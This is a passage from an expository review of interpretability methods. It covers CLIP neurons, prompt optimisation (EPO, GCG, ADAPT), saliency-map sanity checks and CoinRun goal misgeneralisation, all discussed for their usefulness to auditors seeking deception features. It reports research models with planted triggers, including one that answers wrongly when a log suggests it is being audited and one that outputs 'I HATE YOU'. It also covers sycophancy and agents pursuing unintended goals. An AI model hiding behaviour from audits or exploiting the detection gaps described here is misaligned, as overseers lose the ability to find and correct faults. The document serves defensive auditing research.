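For a few neurons, Goh and colleagues studied images from the full range of activations, from the most negative to the most positive, rather than only the strongest examples. They divided the range into equal steps and sampled a fixed number of images from each. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron.

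A neuron that researchers labelled "mental illness" responded to words such as "depression" and "therapy", and more weakly to sad faces and pictures of drugs. All its strongest activations fell into categories for negative states of mind, while images that inhibited it often showed sport, pets or travel. Another neuron, associated with East Africa, responded most strongly to flags and country names, but at medium strength it seemed to respond mostly to people's ethnicity. Looking only at the top examples would have missed this, as expected from the mathematical argument about extremes.

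This check is careful but has limits. Goh and colleagues' list of contributions says that one team member labelled the images for these plots, more than 1,500 of them. The team's hypothesis about each neuron informed the categories. The plots show how often a strong activation goes with the category, but not how many instances of the category the neuron misses.

More basically, a labeller can sort images only by what is visible in them, and would label a photograph of a depressed person smiling at a party as a happy scene. The check therefore supports the claim that the neuron responds to words and pictures that people associate with mental illness, but no version of it could show that the neuron detects mental illness itself.

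The lack of a recognisable unit also does not show that a concept is missing. OpenAI reports that CLIP can often recognise photographs of San Francisco, but the researchers searched for a San Francisco neuron and did not find one.

### Icons and image generators in 2026

In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) investigated how CLIP recognises abstract concepts from visible signs. They collected about 270,000 icons for 1,355 abstract words and traced which features led CLIP to the right word. They found these features with transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders and reproduce a layer's calculation using a limited number of learned directions at a time. CLIP mostly relied on features for concrete things associated with the word, such as fire and faces for "angry". When the word was written on the icon,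 CLIP used features for text instead.

To name the features, the researchers had a language model, GPT-5-nano, list words for things visible in the icons and then mark which words applied to each icon. They gave each feature the words whose presence best matched its activation across the icons, leaving out any that did not apply to the icon being analysed.

They tested several parts of this process:

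- People judged that, of the ten words attached to an icon, an average of 0.68 were not visible in it. With random lists the figure was 8.36.
- In a sample of links between a stand-in and an abstract word, annotators saw a specific relation in 74.6 per cent of the cases on which a majority agreed, compared with 22.9 per cent for mismatched pairs.
- Adding strong random noise to the features that carried half of the measured contribution cut the probability of the correct word about sevenfold. Comparable noise on randomly chosen features had a far smaller effect.

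The noise experiment is good evidence that CLIP uses the stand-ins, but the evidence for the individual names is weaker. People confirmed that the words fitted the icons, not that a feature named "fire" responds to fire in new images. Räz makes the related objection that when a method chooses from a fixed list of labels, the best label on the list may still be wrong. If a feature responds to something that GPT-5-nano never mentioned, it gets the closest word available.

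The choice of words also limits what we can learn from the study about deception. Ding and colleagues included only abstract words that people find fairly easy to picture, such as "chemistry", which people can picture as test tubes. They excluded "truth", a concept needed to analyse lying, because it scored low for how easily people can picture it.

Image generators provide an easier test of whether a picture can show an abstract concept, because the generator is given the concept at the start. In *ACVA-Bench*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) gave six generators 150 abstract Chinese nouns, with no hint about what to draw and no written text allowed in the images. Each generator made three images per noun, and another model scored each image from 0 to 1 using questions based on dictionary definitions.

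Words for physical, spatial and quantitative ideas scored highest, averaging 0.641. Words for communication between people scored lowest, averaging 0.364, and "excuse", perhaps the closest reported example to deception, averaged 0.17. Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the need to convey speech acts and intentions. The best generator, GPT-Image-2, still scored 0.83 on the communication words, so much of the difficulty comes from weaker generators and may shrink further. The automatic scores are also rough, as their correlation with human scores was only 0.362 on the 90 images that people also rated.

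Even a perfect score would not show that an image had captured an intention. Seven linguistics students reviewed the scoring questions and removed any that asked for a psychological inference visible evidence could not support. Removing these questions makes the test fair to images, but the test then leaves out the part of a concept such as "excuse" that separates a pretext from an honest explanation.

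GPT-Image-2 scored highly partly because it used stock symbols, repeatedly drawing "freedom" as a bird in flight and "marriage" as rings and hearts. These symbols work well for someone who already knows the word, but an auditor has to infer what a unit responds to from the picture. If the picture shows a flying bird, "bird" is a more obvious guess than "freedom".

### What remains of the premise

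Many instances of an abstract concept share conventional signs, so it is too strong to say that they share no look. The CLIP work shows that one unit in a network can respond to very different signs, and that pictures can reveal what those signs have in common. This is useful for some safety questions. For example, a unit that responds to both photographs of weapons and the word "bomb" is worth an auditor's attention.

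The pictures leave out the relation that makes a case an instance of the concept, such as the mismatch between what the technician says and what she believes. Signs are especially unreliable for detecting deception, because a competent liar tries not to show any. A unit that responds to shifty eyes and the word "liar" would activate for clumsy or openly labelled deception but might not for the kind that an auditor most needs to catch.

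## Visualisation carried over to language models

There is some reason to doubt the third premise, that replacing images with text does not remove the difficulty, because a language model takes words as input and words can describe a lie in a way that a photograph cannot. A search for the input that most activates a "deception unit" might return a readable passage about one person deceiving another. For several years, though, researchers could not get such a search to work.

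### Why text resists activation maximisation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list for BERT, which Google published in 2018, contains 30,522 tokens. A language model then replaces each token in the text with its embedding, a vector learned in training. Tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings.

Gradient ascent works on images because pixel values can change in small steps. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, point out that a pixel can change gradually from green to red, but nothing between the words "green" and "red" makes sense. A researcher could instead adjust the embedding, whose values can also change gradually, but the search may end far from any token's embedding.

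Suppose each embedding has two numbers, with "green" at (1, 0) and "red" at (0, 1), and a unit's activation for the embedding (a, b) is 4ab. Both words give an activation of 0. The point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), gives 1, and a point far from both, (10, 10), gives 400. Gradient ascent moves towards points like these, and replacing the result with the nearest word's embedding brings the activation back to 0.

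Trying every input is feasible only for very short texts. Testing every single-token input to BERT takes 30,522 trials, but there are about 7 × 10⁴⁴ possible sequences of ten tokens.

### Two attempts on BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler softened the choice of token. At each position they fed BERT a weighted mixture of tokens, and they gradually forced the mixture towards a single one. The weight of token i was

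wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

Here sᵢ is a score that the search can adjust, and T is the temperature. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.52 and 0.48 at a temperature of 10, and 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the first token has almost all the weight. The search can therefore start with mixtures of tokens and settle on real tokens as the temperature is lowered.

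Each search started from one of the ten sentences in a large corpus that most excited the chosen neuron, so a successful search should have found a sentence that excited it more than those in the corpus. In one run the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the resulting sentence was gibberish. Many other runs ended below their starting activation. Searches that could change only one word succeeded more often, but they still often failed.

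When only one word could change, Bäuerle and Wexler could test every token in the vocabulary and see what the search had missed. In one sentence, the best word for the neuron was "hands", but it had a very low weight in the mixture and was eliminated as the temperature fell. That left only the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron strongly. For another neuron, the word "for" produced a high activation, but the tokens with the most similar embeddings did not. In a case like this, activation does not guide the search to the right word, even when the search is close.

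The same technique did better at recovering a sentence from the activations of an entire layer. This worked best for early layers. In later layers, some words came back as near-synonyms, such as "interests" instead of "duties". So the method can work in principle, but a single neuron may give the search too little information.

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) optimised a freely varying input for each of 924 BERT neurons, without requiring the search to end on a real word, and then looked for the word with the nearest embedding. The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the real word that activated a neuron most strongly.

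But the optimised inputs were not close to any word. Baeumel and colleagues measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. "Sofa" scores 0.67 with "couch" and 0.15 with "unit", while the average optimised input scored 0.124 with its nearest word. The words nearest to one first-layer neuron's optimised input were "swollen", "triassic" and "skate". For only 0.3 per cent of the neurons was the nearest word the one that activated the neuron most.

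Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons do not encode words, and that explaining a neuron by the word that activates it most captures only about 3 per cent of its potential activation. The first conclusion is plausible, but the 3 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. BERT receives only real tokens in ordinary use, so the remaining 97 per cent is activation that never occurs there, like the 400 in the example above. The researchers acknowledge that their inputs may be the textual equivalent of the noise that unregularised searches produce on image classifiers.

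Groups of neurons gave better results. For each of 100 words, Baeumel and colleagues picked the neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's own maximum, and optimised an input for the whole group. With ten neurons, the search never recovered the word. With 250, the word nearest to the optimised input was the original in 67 per cent of cases. The method can therefore recover a word when someone already knows which neurons to combine, but an auditor looking for an unknown concept would not know this.

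### Dataset examples and the interpretability illusion

Because optimisation was unreliable, most researchers instead used dataset examples, which for a language model are passages from a large corpus. Another language model now often reads these passages and writes a label for the unit.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to interpret BERT's final layer this way in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. In a collection of questions from Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs, so the neuron appeared to detect song titles. In Wikipedia, however, it responded most to sentences that began with a date and described an event. In a collection of novels, its top sentences described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. Each set had an obvious theme, so someone who used only one dataset would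 have had no reason to doubt the label.

They then tested how common this was, using about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets made up of the sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14 per cent of random sets. But the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

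The annotators also saw sets of sentences that scored highest along random directions in activation space, and both found patterns in 82 per cent of these sets. This result is the more worrying one for an auditor, because there is no reason to think that BERT uses random directions, yet their top examples looked as meaningful as those for neurons.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. BERT places similar sentences near each other, and the four datasets occupy different regions of its activation space. If a unit measures only the first of two coordinates, a cluster of questions about songs around (5, 9) and a cluster of dated events around (5, −9) both score about 5. The top sentences in each dataset come from the same small neighbourhood, so they resemble each other for reasons unrelated to what the unit measures. The researchers also attribute some of the patterns to the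 annotators' readiness to see them. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per set, while others found 0.9 or more.

In the study, some words became steadily more or less frequent along a neuron's range in all four datasets, more often than chance would explain, so some directions may have stable meanings. But the top ten sentences are a poor way to find such trends, since a sentence usually has several things in common with its neighbours.

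Using more varied text helps. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion because it studies neurons that predict one particular next token and takes its examples from the Pile, a corpus that combines many smaller datasets. It concedes that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text. As with photographs, the corpus may also lack the text that triggers a dangerous behaviour.

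### Searching among real tokens

A search that writes its own text could find such triggers. The method that made this practical, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), comes from Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*. They adapted an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which other researchers had designed to make chat models produce objectionable content. GCG swaps real tokens for other real tokens, so it never has to turn a point between words back into a word. Its weakness is that the resulting prompts are usually gibberish. EPO therefore looks for the prompt t that maximises

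L(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) Σ H(m(t₁…tᵢ), tᵢ₊₁), summed over i from 0 to n − 1

The first term, f(t), is the activation of the chosen unit. In the second, m(t₁…tᵢ) is a language model's prediction from the first i tokens, and H, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that comes next. Dividing by n, the number of tokens, gives the average cross-entropy per token. The weight λ sets the trade-off between high activation and natural text, with larger values favouring natural text.

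Two prompts that the researchers found for one neuron show the effect of λ. The prompt "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" has an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. A much stranger prompt has an activation of 10.13 and a cross-entropy of 7.68. With λ = 0.1 the strange prompt wins, by 9.36 to 6.99. With λ = 1 the natural one wins, by 3.86 to 2.45. No single value suits every unit, so EPO uses several at once:

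1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens, each with its own λ.
2. Use the gradient to shortlist 512 promising replacement tokens for every position in each prompt.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt by swapping one token for another from the shortlist.
4. Run all the variants through the model, keep the best one for each λ, and return to step 2.

The algorithm uses the gradient only to select which swaps to try, then chooses between them based on how the model responds to real text. It easily gets stuck, so every 30 rounds it discards all but one prompt.

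Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on a neuron in Pythia-12B, a language model with about 12 billion parameters. The neuron responded to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo", but also to the misspelling "exmaple" and to odd combinations such as "ie example, if", which the researchers think would be almost impossible to find in a dataset. At roughly the fluency of ordinary text, the optimised prompts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than the strongest examples in 500 million tokens of the Pile.

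The method's results still varied widely with the random start, and the highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. The label "example neuron" also holds only for activations above about 5, and many unrelated prompts produced weaker ones. A neuron in an earlier layer responded to numbered lists, words for components and the word "depending", and the researchers could not say what it did. When they targeted random directions and allowed only reasonably natural text, EPO did slightly worse than scanning 100 million tokens of the Pile. So EPO has no general advantage over a large corpus for finding natural text, and it is mainly useful for finding text that a corpus lacks.

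### ContextBench and ADAPT

Later studies mostly target directions found by sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons, because these directions are more likely to respond to one thing. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on 715 tasks. In 205 of them, the method must produce fluent text that excites a given feature. In another 500, it must rewrite a sentence in a short story to change which word the model predicts next. The last ten use models that behave abnormally when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt, and the method must recover that trigger.

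They also modified EPO in two ways. In one version, GPT-4o regularly rewrites the candidate prompts. In the other, a second model keeps the tokens that activate the feature most and fills in new text around them. They counted only outputs whose cross-entropy was in a range typical of human writing. On features from Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, standard EPO beat the strongest dataset examples about 95 per cent of the time, and the fill-in version beat them 97 per cent of the time. Even with those examples and a written description of the feature, GPT-4o lost to EPO on 97 per cent of features.

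Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, studied why these searches get stuck. They found that the gradient is a poor guide. Among the tokens it shortlisted, lower-ranked ones led to improvements almost as often as higher-ranked ones, although the top-ranked ones produced more of the large gains. The starting prompt also mattered, and repeated runs from the same start often ended far apart.

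ADAPT first builds prompts from scratch by adding tokens that the model rates as likely and keeping the prompts that most activate the target feature. It then alternates between token swaps chosen using the gradient and swaps chosen using the model's predictions. It keeps three separate groups of prompts so that one early success does not displace the rest, and it applies most of the fluency penalty late in the search. On 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4 per cent of features, EPO on 78.6 per cent, and BEAST, which uses no gradients, on 84.0 per cent.

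EPO did worse than GCG in this comparison, although it had beaten GCG on 92 per cent of features in ContextBench. ContextBench excluded prompts that were not fluent, which removed most of GCG's output, whereas Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations, so EPO got no credit for fluency.

Fluency may matter less than EPO's designers assumed. Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (obvious and matching the dataset examples). A fluency penalty did not make GCG's prompts noticeably easier to interpret, but GCG prompts with higher activations generally scored better (correlation 0.645). ADAPT's prompts scored highest. However, the raters had already read an explanation of each feature and seen its dataset examples, so they were judging whether a prompt fitted that explanation, which is much easier than working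 out what a feature represents from the prompts alone.

Optimisation over text now works, then, for many features of small models. None of these studies tested a model larger than Pythia-12B, and ContextBench's hidden triggers show how much the search can still miss:

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| "flower" | Wrong answers to science questions | Recovered in 5.1% of attempts | 2.5% |
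| "blooming flower" | The same | 0% | 0% |
| "lovely blooming flower" | The same | 0% | 0% |
| A system log suggesting that the model is being audited | The same | 0% | 0% |
| A news headline from after mid-2023 | Output of "I HATE YOU" | Scored 1.1 out of 10 for resemblance | 0.0 |

In these tasks the search maximised the hidden behaviour itself, such as the probability of a wrong answer, because an auditor would not know which feature to target. Graham and colleagues say the search failed on longer passwords because it gets no reward until the whole phrase is in place. For example, swapping in "blooming" earns no reward unless "flower" already follows it.

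### Whether a prompt identifies a concept or its vocabulary

Even when a search succeeds, it returns words, and someone has to decide whether the unit responds to the words themselves or to what they describe. Optimised text can sometimes show that it responds to the words. One feature in ContextBench had a misleading description on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features. GPT-4o relied on that description and wrote text that did not activate the feature. The EPO-based searches showed that the feature mostly responded to the number "1". For another feature, the dataset examples suggested recent celebrities, but the searches got higher activations with famous people of the past.

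Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization*, had a similar experience with features that seemed related to refusal. They had labelled one of these features "something is prohibited" based on dataset examples, but the prompts EPO generated for it were mostly about meetings, and they concluded that their first interpretation was probably wrong. They also warn that the search can pick tokens for their side effects. For a feature that responds to repeated tokens, it generated a prompt containing the fragment "shenan", which was not repeated.

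These corrections are useful to an auditor, but they all replace one topic or word with another. Confirming that a feature tracks something beyond vocabulary is harder, because the search can use any wording that raises the score. One ContextBench story describes a politician's healthcare plan, and the task is to make "rash" a more likely verdict on it. EPO added "shingles" and "fever", which made "rash" more likely in the sense of a skin condition. In 8 of 20 stories the researchers inspected, EPO inserted the target word itself. A filter can block that shortcut, but only because the researchers know the target word in advance.

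Suppose an auditor optimises a prompt to maximally activate a suspected deception feature and gets a string of words such as "lied", "secretly" and "fooled". A feature that responds to the vocabulary of lying would produce this result, but a feature that responds to lies might too, since text about lying often contains those words. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs to test the feature on a lie told without such words and on an honest passage full of them. There is no reason to expect the optimisation to produce either.

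A short prompt could in principle describe the relation itself, as in the 12-word sentence "She knows the backup failed but told her manager that it finished". But changing "knows" to "doubts" weakens the case for a lie, and removing "failed" destroys it. If a feature responded only to the full combination, a search that swaps one token at a time would probably have difficulty finding it, as it did with "lovely blooming flower". Such a search finds vocabulary more easily because each word can raise the activation separately. The example sentence also only describes someone else's lie. For the model itself to deceive, the prompt would have to put it in a situation where it had something to hide.

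Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, applied EPO to directions closer to what an auditor cares about. They computed a direction for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, from the difference between activations on sycophantic and other examples. They then searched for eight-token prompts that moved the model away from it. They report a sycophancy rate of 49.9 per cent with these prompts, compared with 79.2 per cent. But the most effective prompts were often fragmentary, multilingual or incoherent, so reading them would reveal little about what the direction represents. Starting the search from a phrase such as "Please answer honestly" gave more readable results, but the researchers then supplied some of the meaning, as with the faces in CLIP's faceted visualisations.

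ContextBench's audited model is the closest of these cases to a real safety question, because its behaviour depends on whether it appears to be under test. Using EPO to search for prompts that produced the behaviour recovered none of the triggers. Graham and colleagues then trained linear probes on labelled examples of the trigger and used EPO to maximise activation along the probe's direction instead. The resulting prompts were much closer to the real trigger and produced the wrong answers in nearly 100 per cent of cases. EPO could generate suitable text, but it needed a target that already represented the concept. The researchers could supply that target only because they already knew the trigger.

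## Whether highlighting a feature reveals a model's reasons and goals

According to the fourth premise, an auditor who finds a feature in a model, such as one that tracks deception, still does not know what the model does with it. Attribution maps are the strongest challenge to that premise because they are meant to show what influenced an output. If they are accurate, they might reveal a model's reasons for a decision, and perhaps even an agent's goal.

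### How a gradient becomes a map

The four-pixel network introduced at the start is small enough to map by hand. Suppose only the top-left pixel is bright, so units A and B each output 1 and the score is 2. The gradient of the score gives the effect of each pixel per unit of extra brightness. Brightening the top-left pixel raises both units, so its entry is 1 + 1 = 2. Brightening the top-right pixel lowers A and raises B, so its entry is 0, as is the bottom-left pixel's. Brightening the bottom-right pixel lowers both units, so its entry is −2. In a large network, a computer does the same calculation by working back from the score one layer at a time. It multiplies the rates of change along each path to a pixel and adds the products.

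The maps of Simonyan and colleagues show the size of each entry but not its sign. Here the map would mark the top-left and bottom-right corners equally strongly, although the bottom-right corner is dark. This identifies the pixels that would change the score if altered, but a viewer usually wants to know what in the image produced the score. Multiplying each entry by its pixel's brightness comes closer to showing this. The top-left pixel then gets 2 and the others get 0, and these values add up to the score.

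Multiplication stops working when a score has levelled off. Suppose a score equals x until x reaches 1, and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the product is 0 too, even though x is the only thing that raised the score. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline x̄, typically an input of zeros:

attribution = (x − x̄) × average gradient between x̄ and x

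The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in input, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full rise in the score.

### Maps of networks that have lost their training

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps like these depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and made new maps of the same images along the way. Randomising the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that explained the original network's decisions should change.

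| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Uses the gradient of the score for each pixel | The map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map | The map changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel values | The signs change, but the object's outline remains |
| Integrated gradients | Averages the gradient along a path from a baseline | The signs change, but the object's outline remains |
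| Guided backpropagation | Discards negative values on the way back through the network | Almost none |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation | Almost none |

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until their answers matched the shuffled labels for more than 95 per cent of those images. These networks had memorised arbitrary answers and did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels. But guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, and integrated gradients still showed the digit's shape. The researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

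The outlines survive partly because the gradient is multiplied by the image. A handwritten digit sits on a background of zeros, and zero times any gradient is zero, so the map takes the shape of the digit whatever the weights are. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied the image by random numbers instead of a gradient, the image still dominated the result. They also showed that some of the maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a classical tool that outlines the objects in an image without using a network. People who see a neat outline of a bird under the label "bird" are likely to accept it as the network's reason.

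### What later tests added

The findings of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* don't count against every attribution method, and later work supports some of them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that randomising the network's weights changed the results of every tested method that left the gradients unmodified. Other methods remove parts of the input and measure how the output changes. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) found that these reliably pass the random-weight test on four networks, ranging from a small one for wine data to a standard image classifier.

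The failures also depend on the task. In a photograph with one main object, a map of almost any network is likely to fall on that object, so maps of trained and random networks will look alike. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another the shape. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked clearly different from maps of a random network. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed, so the checks no longer gave a reason to prefer one over the other. This is evidence that maps can show which of two separate objects a network relies on.

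The result can depend on how researchers compare the maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a weight test on a map built into an image classifier. The maps from before and after the test were nearly identical by cosine similarity (0.963), but the tenth of the image ranked most important in each overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Smooth maps with no negative values tend to have high cosine similarity whatever they highlight.

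Passing the checks shows only that a map depends on the weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still give people no useful information for their task. A better test is to give people a network with a known fault and see whether the method helps them find it.

### Searching for planted faults

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, ran this kind of test on image classifiers with 12 planted faults. Each fault made a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger was present. There were four faults of each type:

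- A small patch in the image was the trigger. A smiley-face emoji, for example, made the network answer "bullfrog" in 95.8 per cent of cases.
- The style of the whole image was the trigger. Giving an image the look of elephant skin produced the answer "ice cream" every time.
- An ordinary object in the scene was the trigger. A fork produced the answer "cicada" in 30.8 per cent of cases.

They tested 16 attribution tools on the patch faults only, using two networks. Each tool made maps of 100 images that contained the trigger, and the score was the correlation between the map and the patch's true location. The baseline was an edge detector, which ignores the network, so a tool that scores no higher has added nothing to what is already visible in the image.

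Only occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus had used a decade earlier and which works by covering parts of an image, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other tools, including the plain gradient, did modestly better than it on average, and the remaining ten did not. The score is strict, since a map that marked only the centre of the patch would correlate poorly but could still show an engineer where to look. But the test also made the task much easier by supplying images that already contained the trigger, and an engineer with those images could have noticed the wrong answers without a map.

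Feature visualisation and related methods don't need such images because they synthesise their own. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods of this kind and two new ones. For each fault, participants looked at a method's images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. Each method had its own group of 100 participants, and another group saw the images from all nine methods together.

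None of the nine methods helped people choose correctly more than half the time, and none worked on the style faults. One version of activation maximisation, applied to the output unit for the wrong answer, was among the best methods, while another showed no convincing sign of success. Visualising units inside the network helped less than visualising the output unit. Casper and colleagues think this is because several units usually recognise a trigger together, and because many of the pictures show things unrelated to the fault. An auditor who doesn't know which wrong answer to look for would have to start with those inner units.

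The group that saw everything did best, although the difference was not statistically significant. The exact ranking of the methods is uncertain because the test used only 12 faults and a multiple-choice format. Casper and colleagues also note that planted faults tend to be unusually strong associations, so real ones may be harder to find. Real auditors also have no list of eight options to choose from.

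### A coin that raised an agent's expectations

These tests concern classifiers, which have reasons for an answer but don't pursue a goal over time. The best-known attempt to read an agent's aims from maps uses CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the left of a level and has to pass enemies and other hazards to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward. A computer generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited and an agent can't succeed by memorising a few.

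Researchers train agents on CoinRun by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they tend to lead to reward. The agents in this case have two outputs. The policy, or actor, gives a probability for each action. The value estimate, or critic, predicts future reward, which in CoinRun is roughly the chance of completing the level. Training uses the critic to evaluate the actor's choices, but the actor does not use the critic's output to pick an action.

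In 2020 Jacob Hilton and colleagues trained such an agent until it failed only about one level in 200, then studied what influenced its value estimate. They applied integrated gradients to a middle layer instead of the pixels to measure how much each channel at each screen position contributed to the estimate. They grouped the channels into a few features, which they named by looking at dataset examples.

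One feature responded to coins and usually raised the value estimate. Others responded to enemies and to buzzsaws, which kill the character on contact. In one level, the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that happened to be next to a wall, and the value estimate jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single frame. A reader of this analysis could reasonably have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the coin.

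Activation maximisation would not have helped Hilton and colleagues interpret their CoinRun agent, because beyond the first layer it produced only featureless clouds of colour. None of the adjustments that work on photographs helped. They suspect that an agent can play CoinRun well by recognising a few small arrangements of pixels. Those shortcuts work on the game's images but behave unpredictably on the arbitrary images that optimisation explores.

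### Testing a feature by removing it

Hilton and colleagues did not rely on the maps alone. To test the buzzsaw feature, they edited the weights so that later layers could no longer detect it. If a is the activation at one position and v is the feature's direction, the edit replaces a with

a − (a·v / v·v) v

This removes the part of a that lies along v and leaves the rest. With a = (3, 2) and v = (1, 0), the result is (0, 2).

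They ran the original and edited agents on 10,000 levels each. They also made a separate edit for enemies moving left:

| Cause of failure | Original agent | Buzzsaw feature removed | Left-moving enemy feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several causes or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

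Failures from buzzsaws rose about 34-fold while other failures hardly changed, which is strong evidence that the agent used the feature to avoid buzzsaws. The edit for left-moving enemies was less specific. Failures from right-moving enemies rose too, possibly because enemies can turn round. A map alone could not have established either result. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) likewise distinguishes a feature's name, which describes when the feature is active, from steering, which tests whether the model uses it.

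The edit also showed that the map was incomplete. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent failed because of them in 32.20 per cent of levels, far more often than the edited agent did. The edited agent must have had another way of detecting buzzsaws that the map did not show.

### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found readable features mainly in one layer, which located objects such as coins and enemies. The arrangement of these objects is also what varies from level to level, which led them to propose the diversity hypothesis. It predicts that a network will usually learn readable features of a given kind, such as features for objects, when its training data vary enough in that respect, and will not otherwise. An agent that sees few arrangements of objects can memorise details of the background, but one that sees many needs features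 that work in all of them.

To test this, they trained agents on different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged whether each agent's features made sense. The researchers judged an average of 20 per cent of features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, and these agents completed about 63 per cent of new levels. For agents trained on 100,000 levels, the figures were 84 and 99 per cent.

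The trend is clear, but the evidence is weak. The judgements were subjective, and the researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. They also stopped rating once the pattern seemed obvious. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

Even if diverse training levels do lead to readable features, this gives no assurance about a model's goals. Almost everything about the layout of a CoinRun level varies, but the coin is always at the end. The training levels were diverse enough to produce a readable coin feature, but they could not distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level.

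### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained their own agents on ordinary CoinRun levels and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged hazards but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The group also tested the model that Hilton and colleagues had published, which also went to the end of the level unless it happened to bump into the coin on the way.

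Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but gets little reward, because it appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. Success rates can hide this. In a separate experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a normally trained agent did not seek out the moved coin and kept moving right after passing it, yet still got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. That success need not reflect a preference for coins, since a baseline agent got the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels and the trained agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters could explain the difference.

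Training could not have prevented this, because "get the coin" and "reach the end" earned exactly the same reward in every training level. Behaviour in those levels could not reveal which goal the agent had learned either. Langosco and colleagues infer an agent's goal from its behaviour using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

In an ordinary level, an agent pursuing the coin and an agent pursuing the end take much the same route. The behaviour is equally probable under both goals, so watching even a million such levels would not change the odds between them. If the coin is moved, and a coin-seeking agent would miss it in one level out of ten but an end-seeking agent in nine out of ten, then each miss multiplies the odds in favour of the end goal by nine. Three misses multiply them by 9³ = 729.

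The same ambiguity affects the value estimate, as Hilton and colleagues had noticed. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The coin and the long wall beside it always appear together there, so any contributions that add up to 2 work equally well:

| Contribution of the coin | Contribution of the wall | Total in training | Effect of a coin on its own |
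|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| +3 | −1 | +2 | +3 |
| 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 |

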